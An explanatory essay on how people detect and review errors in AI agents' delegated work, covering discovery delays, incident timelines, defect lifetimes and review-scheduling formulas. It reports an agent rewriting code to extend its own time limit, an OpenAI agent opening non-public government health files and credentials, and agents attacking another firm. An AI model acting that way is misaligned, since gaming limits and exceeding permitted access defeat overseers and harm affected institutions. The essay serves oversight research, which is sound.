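Scientists have a further reason to look at an agent's actions, because a correct-looking result is worth little if the agent reached it by an invalid method. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there give agents repeatable tasks, such as running an analysis or producing a graph, and test whether the agents do them in a way scientists would accept.

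The team lets the agents finish, then examines the results, logs and step records, rather than watching continuously. This is asynchronous delegation with unusually thorough checking, because the purpose of the work is to look for failures. Closer review showed that some tasks that seemed complete depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. This kind of review can therefore find errors that aren't visible in the final result, but the fieldwork doesn't establish what share of them the team finds, or how well a busy scientist with a deadline would do.

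Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. The argument is plausible and fits the research on rare faults, but their fieldwork doesn't measure this effect. It also isn't fully independent support for the other accounts of oversight, because Samir Passi co-wrote the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

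Their report describes a test that the company Sakana AI ran in 2024 on the AI Scientist, an agent meant to carry out research from the first idea to the written paper. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results might see a successful experiment and miss the change, which would be visible in the code.

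## Incident reports and records of errors found late

An agent's error is recorded only when someone finds it, and by then it may have several possible dates. Occurrence is when the agent makes the error, discovery is when someone first recognises it, notification is when the people affected are told, and public disclosure is when everyone else can find out. In the refund rule example, the error occurs at 10:12 and the bookkeeper discovers it three weeks later. Customers are notified when the shop writes to them, and the public may never hear about it.

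Reports often give only one of the dates on which an error occurred, was discovered and was publicly disclosed. Counting from occurrence to public disclosure makes the people checking the work look slower than they were, while dating the incident from its discovery makes it seem that there was no delay.

### An agent in the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

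Most of the dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The announcement date comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Event | Date in Canberra | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June (18 June in the US) | 0 |
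| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Only the first 54 days are evidence about how well anyone was checking the agent. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the access but had not told the agency. OpenAI then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours, and the agency did not confirm the problem until 15 September.

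These delays need different remedies. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the Australian government has accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents immediately and plans to legislate next year. Immediate reporting could remove most of the 29 days, but it can only happen once a company has found the incident.

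OpenAI found this incident after its agents attacked the technology firm Hugging Face in July, which prompted OpenAI to search its records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. The government's own systems had not detected the access. The 54-day delay therefore depended largely on when the Hugging Face attack happened, and is weak evidence of how long such an error would usually stay hidden. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. If so, the delay would have been hours or less, but OpenAI is judging its own monitoring on a case it already knows about.

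OpenAI also did not discover everything at once. In an email of 10 September, it said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but its later public statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling an inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". An organisation that follows this advice will sometimes have to correct its first notice, so its records need a date for each finding as well as for the incident.

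### Invented references in a consultant's report

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, gives the Medicare case a single date, 18 June 2026. It also lists a case from more ordinary office work, in which the consulting firm Deloitte produced a $439,000 report on welfare compliance for an Australian government department. Academics then found that the report cited works that do not exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

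The AI in this case may have been a chatbot and not an agent, but the errors were latent in the same way, because an invented reference looks like any other until someone tries to find the work. Looking up each reference would probably have exposed the false ones, so this seems to be more a failure to look than a failure to recognise an error. The entry gives only one date, 22 August 2025, so it is unclear how long the false references had been in the report before the academics noticed them.

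### How long vulnerabilities last

Two incidents can't establish a typical delay, but software projects have recorded thousands of vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 vulnerabilities with known fixes from 11 projects, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser. The vulnerabilities had been in the code for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, and half had been there for more than 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the code behind Google Chrome, to 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic.

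These lifetimes run from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it, so they include the time between discovery and repair. For a flaw that lasted years, that delay was probably a small part of the total.

Other studies give similar figures. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) finds a median of 1,527 days for 201 vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries, and GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) puts the usual time to detection at about four years. The agreement gives only limited support for these figures, because the two methods err in opposite directions. The cryptography study describes its figure as a lower bound, since it includes only flaws that someone has found. GitHub's figure is probably too high, because security notices often list every version before the fix as affected, even if the oldest ones did not have the flaw.

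Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that an exponential distribution fits the lifetimes well. This is the pattern that appears when a hidden flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any day, however long it has already been there. If m is the average lifetime, the share fixed within t days is

share fixed = 1 − e^(−t/m)

If m is 1,501 days, people would fix 2 per cent of these vulnerabilities within 30 days and 22 per cent within a year. A one-year study of new code would therefore miss nearly four-fifths of the flaws that people eventually find.

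Vulnerabilities are an extreme case, because most cause no errors in ordinary use, whereas the refund rule pays out wrong amounts, which a bookkeeper could notice. The four-year figure therefore applies better to errors that leave no trace in daily work, such as a missing access check, than to errors in general. The figures also predate AI systems that can search code for flaws, so future lifetimes may be shorter. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers, earlier tools that search for flaws automatically by feeding a program unusual inputs, had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of the memory flaws they target.

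### Tracing a defect to its origin

To calculate an error's lifetime, researchers need the date it entered the code, but nobody recorded it as an error at the time. Programmers usually keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores every saved change, or commit, with its author and date. Git's "blame" command lists the commit that last changed each line. Researchers find the commit that fixed a defect and use blame to trace the lines it removed or altered back to the commits they came from.

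The last commit to change a line may not be the one that made it wrong. Suppose an agent writes a faulty refund rule, a colleague renames a variable in it two weeks later, and a developer repairs the rule a week after that. Blame leads to the renaming, so the error appears to be one week old instead of three, and a person appears to have made it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which blame by line identified the commit that introduced a piece of code in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases.

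Omissions are harder to trace because a fix that only adds code, such as a check for discounted orders, removes no old line to follow back. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that developers mostly removed vulnerabilities by adding code, often to check inputs. It also finds that an average of at least four commits contributed to each vulnerability, so a flaw may have no single date of origin. When a fix adds code, Alexopoulos and colleagues trace the lines around it, which amounts to guessing which older code should have contained the check.

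When the traced lines come from several commits, researchers have to choose a date. Suppose three lines date from day 0 and one from day 100, and the fix comes on day 400. The most recent commit gives a lifetime of 300 days, while the commit with the most lines gives 400. Alexopoulos and colleagues use a weighted average:

estimated origin = Σ(b × d) / Σb

Here d is the date of each commit and b is the number of times the tracing leads to it. In the example, the estimated origin is day 25 and the lifetime is 375 days.

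They tested these methods on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins researchers or project maintainers had already identified. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days. Using the most recent commit gave an average that was 347 days too short, and the weighted average was 117 days too long. Errors for single vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the researchers used the method only for averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

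Checking the traced origins by hand may not reveal how many are wrong. The developers of one tracing tool inspected 96 of its results and estimated its accuracy at 96 per cent, but the tool correctly identified only about 40 per cent of the known origins.

A team that keeps its agent's session logs may avoid much of this guesswork. It can look up when the agent wrote the refund rule, even if colleagues have since rewritten the line.

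### Errors missing from the record

Even with perfect tracing, a record of found errors understates how long errors stay hidden, because the ones that take longest to find aren't in it yet. Suppose an agent makes ten errors on the same day, and people find them after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 90, 150, 200, 300 and 425 days. The average delay is 130 days, but a team that calculates it before the last error is found gets a much lower figure.

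| Days since the errors | Errors found | Average delay among found errors | Estimate that includes the unfound errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 12 days | 82 days |
| 100 | 6 | 38 days | 104 days |
| 365 | 9 | 97 days | 138 days |
| 425 | 10 | 130 days | 130 days |

The problem is worst for new agents. In this example, the same errors seem to be found eight times as fast after 30 days as after a year.

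Statisticians call an observation right-censored when it ends before the event they are waiting for. If an error is still hidden after 30 days, for example, they know only that its delay is at least 30 days. The last column of the table uses this partial information by dividing the total days that all errors, found and unfound, have spent hidden so far by the number found. After 30 days, the total is 5 + 10 + 20 + (7 × 30), or 245 days, and dividing by three gives 82. This method assumes that a hidden error is equally likely to be found on any day, as in the exponential pattern.

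It also requires the team to know that seven errors remain unfound. In ordinary work nobody knows this, so the unfound errors are missing from the data altogether, which statisticians call truncation. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the team knows how many it planted and when. Without them, a team can at least compare agents over equal periods, for example by counting the errors found within 30 days of each job.

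By the same reasoning, the 54-day discovery delay in the Medicare case may turn out to be short compared with others. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If the review finds an incident from that month, it will have gone undiscovered for around eleven months.

### Later fixes to agents' code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used a fixed period of this kind, following 4,505 merged pull requests from AI agents in popular public projects for 30 days each. In 22.9 per cent of cases, a later fix changed one of the same files. People and a language model compared the two changes and found that only 4.5 per cent of the pull requests had a fix that repaired the original work, so counting every fix to the same file would have overstated the figure about fivefold.

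Half of the fixes within the 30 days came in the first week. The share of all errors that surface within a week may be lower, because the researchers could not see fixes after day 30. For example, they would have missed a fix to the refund rule made after five weeks.

Within the same projects and months, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents may have made more errors, or people may have looked harder at agents' code after merging it. The agent that wrote the code opened about 70 per cent of the fixes, but a person may have noticed the problem and asked the agent to repair it, so this doesn't show that agents found their own errors.

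New agents are again hard to assess because much of their work is too recent to follow up. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to drop 67 of the 130 Claude Code pull requests because people had merged them less than 30 days before the data ended. Two of the other 63 had a verified fix, which is compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects for about a year. Agent-written and human-written lines were later changed at similar rates overall, but the rate of corrections was 46 per cent higher for agents' code. Agents' code also received about 6 per cent more maintenance for every additional 10 percentage points of a project's changes that were merged without review. Projects that skip reviews may have other weaknesses, so this doesn't establish that reviewing would have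 prevented the corrections.

Studies of how long agents' code lasts have reached conflicting conclusions. *Will It Survive?* (2026), by Rahman's group, finds that agents' lines were about 17 per cent less likely to change at any given time than people's lines in the same project, if each pull request counts equally. Rahman and colleagues later analysed the code in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than people's code. For Devin, to which developers delegate whole tasks, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code changing sooner when the researchers treated every line as independent. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce. Treating lines as independent greatly exaggerates the evidence because one commit can rewrite a thousand of them.

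They also found that Xia and Miller's result about corrections depends on how researchers classify the reasons for a change, so the higher correction rate is less certain than the study's size suggests.

The survival of code is a poor measure of its quality. A line may stay unchanged because it is right, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. The refund rule would count as surviving code for three weeks.

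### The cost of late repair

Software engineers have long held that errors found late cost far more to fix than errors found early. Barry Boehm set out this claim in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as doing so during requirements and design, though closer to five times as much for small, non-critical systems. The reasoning is that other work comes to depend on the error, so a late repair means changing and retesting more.

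Tim Menzies and colleagues tested Boehm's claim in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), using records from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014. They found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to resolve problems later. The projects all followed a disciplined development process, which may have kept late repairs easy. Boehm's claim could still hold for a mistaken assumption that a whole system relies on, even if many ordinary errors get no harder to fix over time.

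Both sides are arguing about the cost of repair, which leaves out the harm the error does before anyone finds it. A simple model includes both:

total cost = cost of repair + (harm per day × days until the error stops)

Suppose correcting the refund rule takes £50 of a developer's time, whether at eleven o'clock or three weeks later. If the shop makes four refunds a day that are each £12 too high, it loses £48 a day, or £1,008 in 21 days. The error costs £50 in total if the developer finds it before deploying the code, and £1,058 if the bookkeeper finds it three weeks later. The total is about twenty times higher even though the repair costs the same, so Menzies and colleagues' finding is no reason to put off checking.

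Harm doesn't always build up steadily. An error in code does no harm until someone runs the code. In the Medicare case, the agent had already opened the files, and finding out sooner would not have undone that. But the weakness in the portal remained for another 88 days, and someone else could have used it in that time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The delay itself also did harm, because the government complained partly about how long OpenAI had taken to tell it.

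Agents may make late repairs even easier, since they can already write many of the fixes, but that would not reduce the harm an error does before it is fixed.

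## Measures that can replace reaction time

A driver succeeds if the response takes less time than the time budget allows. Someone who delegates work to an agent succeeds if

discovery delay + repair time < recovery window

Suppose the agent writes the wrong refund rule at 10:12 on Monday, and the shop will pay the first affected refund at 10:12 on Thursday. The recovery window, W, is then three days. If it takes half a day to correct, test and deploy the code, someone has to find the error by late Wednesday evening. The developer's review at 11:00 on Monday came more than two days before that deadline. It failed because he didn't see the error, so a faster review would not have helped.

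Engineers already apply a rule of this form to the electronics in cars. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that under the safety standard ISO 26262, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the time between the fault and the hazardous event it would cause. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) uses the same intervals for the software of connected devices. Takeover experiments measure only reaction time, but in delegated work, detecting a fault usually takes much longer than reacting to it.

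The recovery window has a less definite end than a driver's time budget, because it depends on what cost is acceptable. A shop can write to the customer after one wrong refund, but after a hundred it may prefer to write off the money. A team therefore has to decide at what cost it considers the window closed, and this limit will differ between kinds of error.

### Hidden faults in maintenance theory

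Maintenance engineers have long studied how often to inspect for hidden faults. In *Delay Time Modelling*, Wang describes a well-known model, published by Barlow and Proschan in 1965, in which staff inspect a machine at times fixed in advance and only an inspection can reveal that it has failed. Wang considers the model appropriate for equipment such as fire extinguishers, which can stop working without anyone noticing. The best schedule balances the cost of inspections against the loss incurred while a failure remains undiscovered.

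Christer introduced a different model in 1976, in work on building maintenance, and he and Waller first applied it to industrial machines in 1984. In this model, a machine develops a defect but keeps working until it breaks down, which everyone notices at once. The delay time runs from when an inspection could first reasonably be expected to reveal the defect until the breakdown. An inspector can prevent the breakdown during that time.

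The delay time depends on who is looking. In one of Wang's examples, a car's exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver gets virtually no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. Similarly, someone who compares the code with the shop's refund policy can find the refund rule from 10:12 on Monday, without having to wait for a complaint.

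Many maintenance programmes use a similar quantity called the P-F interval, which runs from a detectable potential failure to the failure itself. Wang points out that this interval is usually treated as constant, whereas Christer's delay time varies between defects. Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination* describes how the US Naval Air Systems Command uses the P-F interval for faults that affect safety. In the command's manual, the time between inspections is the P-F interval divided by the number of inspections that should fall within it. That number depends on the acceptable chance of missing the fault.

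An agent's error shares features with both models. Like a broken fire extinguisher, the refund rule has already failed when the developer returns, but like Christer's defects, the failure eventually becomes apparent. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses a system that fails at one time and shows symptoms later. The failure costs money at a constant rate until an inspection or the symptoms reveal it.

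### The average delay under regular reviews

The simplest case assumes that a developer reviews all of the agent's standing work every T days, including work that he has passed before. Each review finds any given error with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier reviews. If errors are equally likely to arise at any moment, the next review comes T/2 days later on average. The developer needs an average of 1/p reviews to find an error, so 1/p − 1 of them are unsuccessful, and each unsuccessful review adds T days. Therefore

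mean discovery delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The chance of missing the error in k reviews is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

chance of discovery within k reviews = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows the results for daily reviews at illustrative values of p. The second value, 0.4, is close to the share of silent defects that programmers repaired in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

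| p | Mean discovery delay | Found within three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 days | 49% |
| 0.4 | 2 days | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 days | 99% |
| 1 | 0.5 days | 100% |

If reviews are perfect, the mean delay is half the review interval. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on reliability, finds the same. But Wang reports that case studies using Christer's model did not support the assumption that inspections are perfect.

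Doubling p, the chance that a review catches an error, shortens the mean delay before detection more than doubling the number of reviews does. If p is 0.4, reviewing twice a day instead of once cuts the mean delay from 2 days to 1, while doubling p to 0.8 cuts it to 0.75 days. But doubling p may take much more than twice the effort.

A mean delay shorter than the recovery window doesn't guarantee that people find most errors in time. With a three-day window and a half-day repair, the developer has 2.5 days to find the error. That period is equally likely to contain two or three daily reviews, depending on when the error arises. If p is 0.4, the chance of finding the error is 64 per cent with two reviews and 78 per cent with three, or 71 per cent on average. The developer would miss the window for 29 per cent of errors, even though the mean delay is two days. A team therefore needs to track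 the share of errors found in time as well as the mean delay.

The team can also start with the share it is willing to miss, as the navy's manual does. If that share is a, the number of reviews it needs is

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

If a is 5 per cent and p is 0.4, n is 5.9, so the team needs six reviews. To fit them into 2.5 days, it would have to review the work every ten hours. Few teams would do this, so most would have to raise p, accept more misses or lengthen the window.

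### Errors that are harder to see than others

These formulas assume that every error is equally easy to find, which was far from true in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Suppose, again for illustration, that reviewers' probability of finding an error is 0.08 for half of an agent's errors and 0.72 for the other half, so the average is still 0.4.

| Daily reviews | All errors have a p of 0.4 | Half have 0.08, half 0.72 |
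|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found in first review | 40% | 40% |
| Share of remaining errors found in second review | 40% | 23% |
| Share of remaining errors found in third review | 40% | 13% |
| Found within three reviews | 78% | 60% |
| Mean discovery delay | 2 days | 6.4 days |

The easy errors take less than a day to find on average, but the hard ones take 12 days. A team that measured only the first review would see no difference between the two columns. The difference appears in later reviews, where the reviewer finds a smaller share of the remaining errors each time. The reviewer is as good as before but has already removed most of the easy errors, so a team could mistake the decline for complacency or fatigue.

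The formulas also assume that a second review is a fresh attempt. A fixed test run on unchanged code gives the same result every time, so its p is close to 1 for some errors and 0 for the rest. Running it every hour won't catch an error it missed the first time. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examines checks that agents wrote to detect failures in their own programs. Codex's checks missed 52 per cent of failures in the game Seaquest and 89 per cent in AppWorld, another of the five test domains. They caught all eight failures in a third domain, Craftax, so an average across domains would be a poor guide to any one of them.

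An agent that keeps working on faulty code is also a poor reviewer of that code. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents that add features to a program in stages. In 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not detect the earlier error. It detected the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. A developer who expects the agent to find its own mistakes in later stages is relying on a detection probability of about 0.05 per stage.

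Repeated reviews are therefore more useful if the reviewer or the method changes. A second reviewer may think of discounted orders when the first did not, and the first may think of them if he tests the code on last month's real orders instead of reading it again.

### Work that people review only once

Many teams review a change before accepting it and then don't look at it again until something goes wrong. In that case, the mean delay is

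time until the review + (1 − p) × further time until a missed error surfaces

Suppose the first review comes half a day after an error on average, each review has a probability p = 0.4 of catching the error, and missed errors surface in use after another 60 days on average. If the developer reviews the work only once, the mean delay before an error is found is 0.5 + 0.6 × 60, or 36.5 days. The mean delay is 2 days if the developer reviews all existing work every day, including work already reviewed.

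Reviewing the work immediately would save only half a day. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 would cut the mean delay to 12.5 days, and making missed errors surface in 30 days instead of 60 would cut it to 18.5. The shop could make errors surface sooner by automatically comparing every refund with the original payment. Nobody would need to think of discounts, because any refund larger than the payment is suspicious.

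A second review a week after the first would also cut the mean delay, to about 24 days if the developer checks everything again and is as likely to find each remaining error as he was the first time. This assumes that a missed error is equally likely to surface on any day. The second review will help less if most of the missed errors are hard to see.

### How often to review

Reviews take time, so the shortest possible delay isn't always worth having. Let c be the cost of a review, r the number of errors the agent makes per day, and h the loss per day from each undiscovered error. If the developer reviews all standing work every T days,

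cost per day = c/T + r × h × T(1/p − 1/2)

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best review interval, T*:

T* = √(c / (r × h × (1/p − 1/2)))

For example, if a review costs £40, the agent makes one error every ten days, each undiscovered error costs £200 a day, and p is 0.4, then T* is one day.

| Days between reviews | Cost of reviews per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
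|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £80 | £20 | £100 |
| 1 | £40 | £40 | £80 |
| 2 | £20 | £80 | £100 |
| 4 | £10 | £160 | £170 |

Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, derive a more general schedule for inspections that can miss a failure. If inspections take no time and failures occur at a constant rate, their result reduces to this formula. If inspections are also perfect, it becomes the square root of 2c/(r × h), which has the same form as the classic formula for how often a shop should reorder stock, given the costs of placing orders and storing goods.

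The team doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. In the table, reviewing twice as often as the optimum, or half as often, raises the total by only a quarter. Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal inspection schedule for one kind of machine with three simpler approximations and found that the expected costs differed by less than half a per cent.

The square root also means that the interval should change less than the error rate does. If the agent makes ten times fewer errors, T* rises from 1 day to 3.2 days. A developer who switches from daily reviews to one every three days after this improvement isn't complacent. If he switches to monthly reviews, his total cost is about £121 a day instead of £25, so he is checking far too rarely. Moray and Inagaki wanted this kind of standard before anyone called an observer complacent.

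Errors that nobody finds can distort this calculation. Suppose the developer counts only the errors that his first reviews catch, 0.04 a day instead of 0.1, and assumes that his reviews catch everything. He would calculate an interval of 3.2 days when the right answer is 1 day. For cases where nobody knows the probability of failure, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a more cautious schedule, designed to limit the expected cost in the worst case.

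The formula can also help a team choose between quick and thorough reviews. At the best interval, the cost per day depends on c × (1/p − 1/2), so the best kind of review is the one with the smallest product. For the £40 review with a p of 0.4, the product is 80. An £80 review that raises p to 0.7 is slightly better, at 74, but one that raises p only to 0.6 is worse, at 93. The cost of a review should include time spent on false alarms.

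If later work depends on an error, each day of delay may add more loss than the day before. In the *FeatureArc* tests, agents still failed 45 per cent of the stages in which their own checks covered every requirement, and 62 per cent of those failures followed an earlier error that the agent had not detected. Suppose the daily loss starts at zero and grows by the same amount each day, so that the total loss grows with the square of the delay. Replacing errors that all have a p of 0.4 with the earlier mix of easy and hard errors would then raise the average loss about 18-fold, while the mean delay would rise only about threefold.

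Assuming that every review costs £40 is also optimistic, because standing work grows with every job. A team could limit each review to the parts where errors would do the most harm.

### Checking before an irreversible action

The interval formula fails when the loss comes all at once. If an agent deletes a customer database that has no backup, finding the deletion after an hour is no better than finding it after a week, so more frequent reviews don't reduce the loss. Because the recovery window is effectively zero, the only useful check is one made before the agent acts.

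In maintenance engineering, *Optimal scheduling of inspections* (1991) describes a system that can fail catastrophically, with tests that sometimes miss a problem or report one that doesn't exist. Inspections help because the system deteriorates before it fails, so staff can take corrective action in time. An agent may issue a deletion command without any such deterioration beforehand.

A check before an action is worth making if

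prevalence × p × loss > cost of the check

Prevalence here is the share of actions of a given type that are harmful. Suppose one in a thousand commands of one type would destroy data worth £20,000, and a person who reads each request carefully stops half of the harmful ones. Each check then saves £10 on average, which is more than the £1 cost of a minute's attention. If a command could do at most £200 of damage, the check would save at most 10 pence on average, and the developer would do better to let the agent carry on.

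This calculation also shows why asking about every action can be self-defeating. If constant requests make people careless, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, p could fall from 0.5 to 0.04. A check on the £20,000 command would then save only 80 pence, which is not worth the minute it takes, even though the command is as dangerous as before. An agent that asks only about irreversible actions is more likely to get a careful answer.

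The best time to check therefore depends on how the loss arises.

| How the loss arises | Example | Main measure | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows while the error stays hidden | Wrong refunds go out every day | Mean discovery delay | At regular intervals |
| It comes suddenly at a later date | A batch of refunds goes out on Friday | Share of errors found and repaired before that date | Several times before the date |
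| It comes immediately and nobody can undo it | The agent deletes data that has no backup | Share of harmful actions stopped | Before the action |

A team can often move an action into a safer row. A backup makes a deletion reversible. If the shop holds every refund for three days before paying it, people have three daily reviews in which to find a faulty rule before it loses money. With a p of 0.4, they would find it in 78 per cent of cases, but they would also have to repair it before the payment goes out. Customers would wait longer for their money.

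When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Reversibility gives people more time to correct a mistake, and limits on what an agent can do prevent some harmful actions without anyone having to notice them.

Even a careful check before an action can fail. A developer may approve a command that looks harmless and learn only from its results that it changed the wrong files. For important actions that people can partly undo, a team may need to check both the action beforehand and its results afterward.

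### Estimating the detection probability

All these calculations need a value for p, and the most direct way to estimate it is to plant faults. For example, *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test with 65 defects planted in scientific code written by AI, and 69 control changes without a planted defect. Automated checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the 65 defects. With a sample of this size, the true share stopped could still be as low as about 92 per cent.

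The researchers also recorded why the AI reviewer objected. It rejected 46 of the planted defects, but two of those rejections were for reasons other than the defect. An author who fixes only what the reviewer complained about could leave the defect in place. The researchers used the controls to count false alarms. In a comparison of eight models, the three GPT models found the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most controls. Most of their objections to the controls were about real weaknesses in the tests or code, so some of these false alarms may have been useful.

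A team can also have two people review the same work separately. If one person finds 10 errors and the other finds 6 of those 10, this suggests a p of 0.6 for the other person. This method needs no planted errors, but it overestimates p when some errors are easier to see, because both people tend to find the easy ones. With the earlier mix of easy and hard errors, it would give a p of about 0.66 when the true average is 0.4.

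A third estimate can come from ordinary records. *A delay-time model for repairable machinery* shows how to estimate the best inspection interval from the times of failures and the number of defects inspectors found, using medical equipment as an example. A software team could compare the errors reviewers caught with those that surfaced later. If reviewers caught 12 errors in January's work and another 8 have surfaced since, p is at most 0.6, and the estimate will fall if more surface.

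None of these methods alone can give a team a precise figure for p, but the team may not need one. If p were 0.2 instead of 0.4 in the £40 example, the best interval would fall from 24 hours to 16, a modest change given how uncertain the error rate and the loss usually are.

### Where reaction time still matters

Reaction time matters when someone has received a warning and the damage is growing by the minute. Suppose a faulty agent sends ten wrong emails a minute and stops by itself after an hour. A monitoring program raises an alarm after one minute in 60 per cent of such cases, and an employee then takes nine minutes to respond and stop the agent. The agent sends 100 wrong emails when there is an alarm and 600 when there isn't, for an average of 300.

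| Share of cases with an alarm | Time to respond | Average number of wrong emails |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 minutes | 300 |
| 60% | 4 minutes | 270 |
| 80% | 9 minutes | 200 |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 105 |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 56 |

Reaction time matters more as detection improves. When the monitor misses 40 per cent of cases, a faster response makes little difference, because most of the wrong emails come from the missed cases. When it misses only 1 per cent, the faster response nearly halves the damage. If the company can let the monitor stop the agent automatically, it may not need a fast human response, but a false alarm would then interrupt useful work.

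People who watch an agent live may also have only seconds to prevent a harmful action. The driving experiments apply most directly to this situation, including their finding that people can see a hazard and still not act. Watching is a poor substitute for a permission request here, because the agent doesn't wait for the person to decide.

For most finished work, the response that matters takes hours or days. Suppose a shop's next refunds go out on Thursday. A developer who finds the faulty refund rule on Monday has found it in time, but the wrong refunds may still go out if the shop deploys corrections only once a fortnight.
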